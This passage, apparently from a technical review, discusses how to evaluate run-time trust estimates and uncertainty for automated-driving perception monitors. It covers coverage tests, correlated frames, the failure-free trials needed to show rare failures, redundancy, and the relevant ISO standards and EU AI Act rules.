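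False-alarm rate = alarms during healthy operation / hours of healthy operation

Delay = time of the alarm − start of the fault

Missed faults are left out of the average detection delay, which can make a poor monitor look fast. Suppose one monitor detects 60 of 100 injected faults, all within one second, and another detects 95 with an average delay of two seconds. The first has the shorter average delay because its average excludes the difficult faults it missed.

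A low alarm threshold shortens the delay but raises the number of false alarms. When Griebel's group quadrupled one sensor's noise in *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022), the classical NIS test reacted sooner than the group's own scores but also flagged a healthy sensor. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the NIS limits were narrowed to account for each curve being an average of 200 runs, while the threshold formula for the new scores does not include the number of runs.

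In the same study, the sensor's detection probability later fell from 0.9 to 0.6, so it lost a third of its detections. The score for missed detections reacted quickly, but the overall score rose slightly and never crossed its threshold. In a pedestrian detector, that would be a serious failure of the overall score. The curves are also averaged over 200 runs, so they don't show how individual runs went. The average can cross the threshold after ten steps even if the alarm comes much later, or not at all, in some runs.

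### Why only coverage tests the uncertainty mass

Suppose one car's detector has passed 8 of 8 checks, and another's has passed 899 of 998. With prior weight W = 2 and base rate a = 0.5, the estimated probability of success P is 0.90 for both, but the uncertainty u is 0.2 for the first and 0.002 for the second. If the true success rate is 0.80, both estimates get the same Brier score, calibration error and separation on later checks, because those measures use only P. An alarm triggered by P would also go off at the same time for both.

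The two cars differ in the range they give for the true rate. The first car's 95% range runs from 0.66 to almost 1 and includes 0.80. The second car's range runs from 0.88 to 0.92 and excludes it. Coverage counts how often such a range is right:

Coverage = runs in which the range contains the true rate / all runs

Coverage for 95% ranges should be close to 95%. It falls if u is too small, because the ranges are too narrow, and approaches 100% if u is too large, because the ranges are uselessly wide. A car could reach full coverage by always giving a range from 0 to 1, so engineers should also report the average width.

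The tests also need to vary the true success rate. After ten clean checks, the 95% range is 0.715 to 0.998. A detector with a true success rate of 0.999 passes all ten checks in 99% of runs, but its true rate is above that range. After a failure the range is lower still, so it never contains the true rate, and coverage for this detector is zero. This happens because the upper limit is too low. A safety case needs only a lower limit, and testing that limit alone avoids the problem.

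Measuring coverage requires the true rate, which is easy to obtain in simulation. A thousand repetitions are enough to measure a coverage of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. With real recordings, engineers can draw many small groups of drives from a large labelled collection, form an opinion from each group, and check how often the opinion's range contains the pass rate of the whole collection. They should draw complete drives rather than individual frames, because frames from the same drive resemble one another.

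### What the main studies tested

| Study | Data | Compared with | Measure | Coverage checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, roadside unit | 14 real approaches with hand labels, plus a simulated map shift | No other method | Separation of correct and faulty recordings | No |
| Griebel and colleagues, tracking filter | Simulation with changes in noise and motion | NIS | Shape of the curves | No |
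| *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* | Simulation with three injected changes | NIS | Threshold crossings of averaged curves | No |
| Herd and Heinemann, traffic cones | Simulation | No other method | Course of belief and uncertainty mass | No |
| Orf and colleagues, whole driving system | Real recordings without a record of failures | The same system with altered opinions | Change in the opinions | No |
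| Herd and colleagues, CUBICS simulation | Simulation with known failure rates | The known rates | Agreement in a plot | In one run |
| Herd and colleagues, CUBICS with a detector | 10,000 real labelled images | One pooled estimate | P and u for each situation | No |
| Ullrich and colleagues, TrustMHE | Simulated traffic | The network alone | Crashes and progress | No (it has no u) |
| Groß and colleagues, uncertainty wrapper | Traffic-sign images with artificial defects | Simpler rules | Brier score and overconfidence | Partly |

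The CUBICS simulation comes closest to a coverage test. In all eight situations, the true rate fell within the uncertainty range of the final opinion. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because ranges that contain the true rate only 80% of the time would still contain it in all eight situations in about 17% of runs. The researchers have published their code, so repeating the simulation a thousand times would take little effort.

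Outside driving, Cerutti and colleagues compared the error each method implied with its actual error, which also tests the stated uncertainty. For the Subjective Logic operators, the implied error was slightly lower than the actual error. This is one of the few measurements of this kind.

Confidence statements computed from an opinion can't show whether the opinion is right. Müller and colleagues derived at least 90% confidence in each case that the roadside unit's success rate was 90% or more in the correct recordings and 70% or less in the faulty ones. These figures restate the method's output, so testing them requires an independent count of how often the unit was right.

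The last column shows the most important gap in this research, because the uncertainty mass is the main thing Subjective Logic adds to a plain probability.

### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand checks

Correlated frames are the most likely reason for poor coverage. Suppose a monitor checks the detector in 1,000 consecutive video frames, and the results of neighbouring frames have a correlation ρ of 0.9. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further frame, to 0.81 after two frames and 0.73 after three, the variance of the pass rate is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 19 times as large as for independent frames. The frames are then worth this many independent checks:

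n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 1,000 × 0.1/1.9 = 52.6

The uncertainty mass should therefore be 2/(52.6 + 2) = 0.037, but the counting rule gives 2/1,002 = 0.002. For 900 passes and 100 failures, the correction widens the 95% range from 0.88–0.92 to about 0.79–0.95. Without the correction, the range is less than a quarter as wide as it should be and contains the true value roughly 35% of the time.

A faster camera does not increase the number of independent checks. If it records three times as many frames over the same stretch of road, the correlation between neighbouring frames rises to 0.965, and the 3,000 frames are still equivalent to about 53 independent checks.

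Engineers apply the correction by dividing the counts of passes and failures by 19 before using the counting rule. They can estimate ρ from labelled drives. The formula assumes that the correlation fades over time, but a dirty lens or fog bank can affect every frame of a drive. In that case even 53 is too many, and counting separate drives or encounters is safer.

Most of the methods in the table don't make this correction. The roadside unit's prediction test reduces the weight of dependent samples by a fixed factor. Herd and Heinemann leave the correlation between their ten-frame windows to future work.

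### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

Engineers often want to show that a failure is very rare, and the counting rule limits how quickly they can do so. After N trials without a failure, with W = 2 and a = 0.5, the expected failure rate is:

1/(N + 2)

An expected rate of one in a million therefore takes about a million clean trials. Even then, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is higher. For 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, N has to satisfy:

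(1 − 0.000001)^(N + 1) = 0.05

This gives about three million clean trials. A single failure along the way raises the number to 4.7 million.

If each trial is a separate encounter with a pedestrian and a car has 20 of them a day, one car would need about 410 years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need 150 days. Salako and Muhammad point out that results like theirs apply only between significant changes to the software or the surroundings, so this fleet would never finish the trials if it received a retrained detector every three months.

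The monitor also has to be accurate enough. If it raised a false alarm in one of every 10,000 trials, it would record about 300 failures in three million trials, even if the detector never failed.

Using an optimistic base rate to save time makes the estimate unstable. Suppose engineers assume a failure rate of one in a million from the start (a = 0.999999). After 1,000 clean trials, the projected failure rate is two in a billion. One failure then raises it to one in a thousand, about 500,000 times as high. The 1,000 trials don't justify the two-in-a-billion estimate or such a large jump.

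#### Two networks instead of one

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed. If two networks fail independently, and the system fails only when both do, a failure rate below one in a thousand for each network brings the joint rate below one in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* adds that each network's rate must be shown with slightly higher confidence to keep the confidence in the combined claim at 95%. At 97.5%, each network needs about 3,700 trials without a failure, far fewer than three million.

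The saving depends on independence. For two networks with the same failure rate p and a correlation ρ between their failures, the paper gives the joint failure rate as approximately:

ρ·p + p²

With p = 0.001 and a correlation of 0.1, the joint rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the target. The original calculation holds only if the correlation is far below 0.001, and showing that takes about as many trials as testing the two networks together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends modelling the causes that components share in a Bayesian network, a graph that links each event to the events it depends on. This model makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

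#### Long runs without a failure

Dependence between trials weakens the evidence from a single network too. Salako and Muhammad examined a model in which the next result can depend on the previous one, and calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify in a failure rate below 1%. This confidence rose at first with each failure-free trial, but unless the assessor was certain that the trials were independent, it eventually fell towards zero as more failure-free trials accumulated. This happens because a very long run without failures can also come from conditions that stay easy for a long time. For example, a million failure-free encounters on dry summer days are evidence only about performance in those conditions.

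### How detailed the failure records must be

A monitor that allows or stops a manoeuvre can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but a log of its failures may not record which kind each was. Salako and Muhammad asked whether an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can still reach a cautious conclusion.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than choosing a complete prior distribution. The method then finds the prior that fits these beliefs but gives the claim the least support. In one example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that a monitor's failure rate meets a target of about one in ten billion. After observing the monitor, the assessor needs to be 95% confident that the rate does not exceed a chosen upper limit.

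Whether the log records the type of each failure matters only once a failure has occurred. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who does not know it needs only about a thousandth as many. The assessor with less information therefore reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both used the least favourable prior.

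This happens because an assessor who knows the type of an error can consider that a good monitor might almost never make that type. If a good monitor almost never misses a danger, for example, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. An assessor who has only the total number of errors cannot draw that inference. If the assessor who knows the type cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one type of error, the justified confidence falls to zero after one failure of a known type, and no number of correct decisions restores it.

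For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures into misses and false alarms, then using the lowest result. With two failures, there are three possible splits.

Their numbers are illustrative, and they assume that every recorded failure was real. Subjective Logic would not reveal the problem, because each opinion starts from one fixed prior. If the base rates match, the projected probability of a failure is the same whether the car keeps one total or counts missed pedestrians and needless braking separately. The car should still count them separately, because their consequences are very different. Salako and Muhammad also suggest recording the software version, the operating conditions and the sensor data behind each decision, so that someone can judge the decision later.

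### What standards and the EU AI Act require

ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with hazards from malfunctions. A detector that runs exactly as designed and still misses a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality". As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, the standard calls for measures in design, verification and validation, and for activities while the vehicles are in use. Manufacturers have to watch for hazards that emerge in the field and respond to them, but the standard does not prescribe a particular calculation for this.

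ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It gives guidance on building safety arguments for AI components, including measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of ISO standard.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that they log events automatically and people can oversee them, and to collect data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components.

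None of these four documents treats a run-time trust estimate as sufficient evidence of safety. A manufacturer can include one in a safety case but has to justify the method. ISO 26262 leaves some room for this because, as Herd and colleagues note, it recognises arguments from proven use, although it does not explain how to construct them for a learned component whose performance depends on the situation. They also report that safety cases currently combine statistics for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

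Herd and Heinemann expect periodic summaries to be more useful to regulators and auditors than a live stream of opinions. A summary could show which claims lost support, which violations caused the loss and what the manufacturer did about them.

Standards and regulators ultimately deal with harm, whereas the estimate describes a component. To convert the estimate into a risk of harm, engineers need to know how often the car depends on the detector, how often a miss leads to a collision, and how severe the collision would be. Salako and Muhammad list this conversion among the things their method still lacks.
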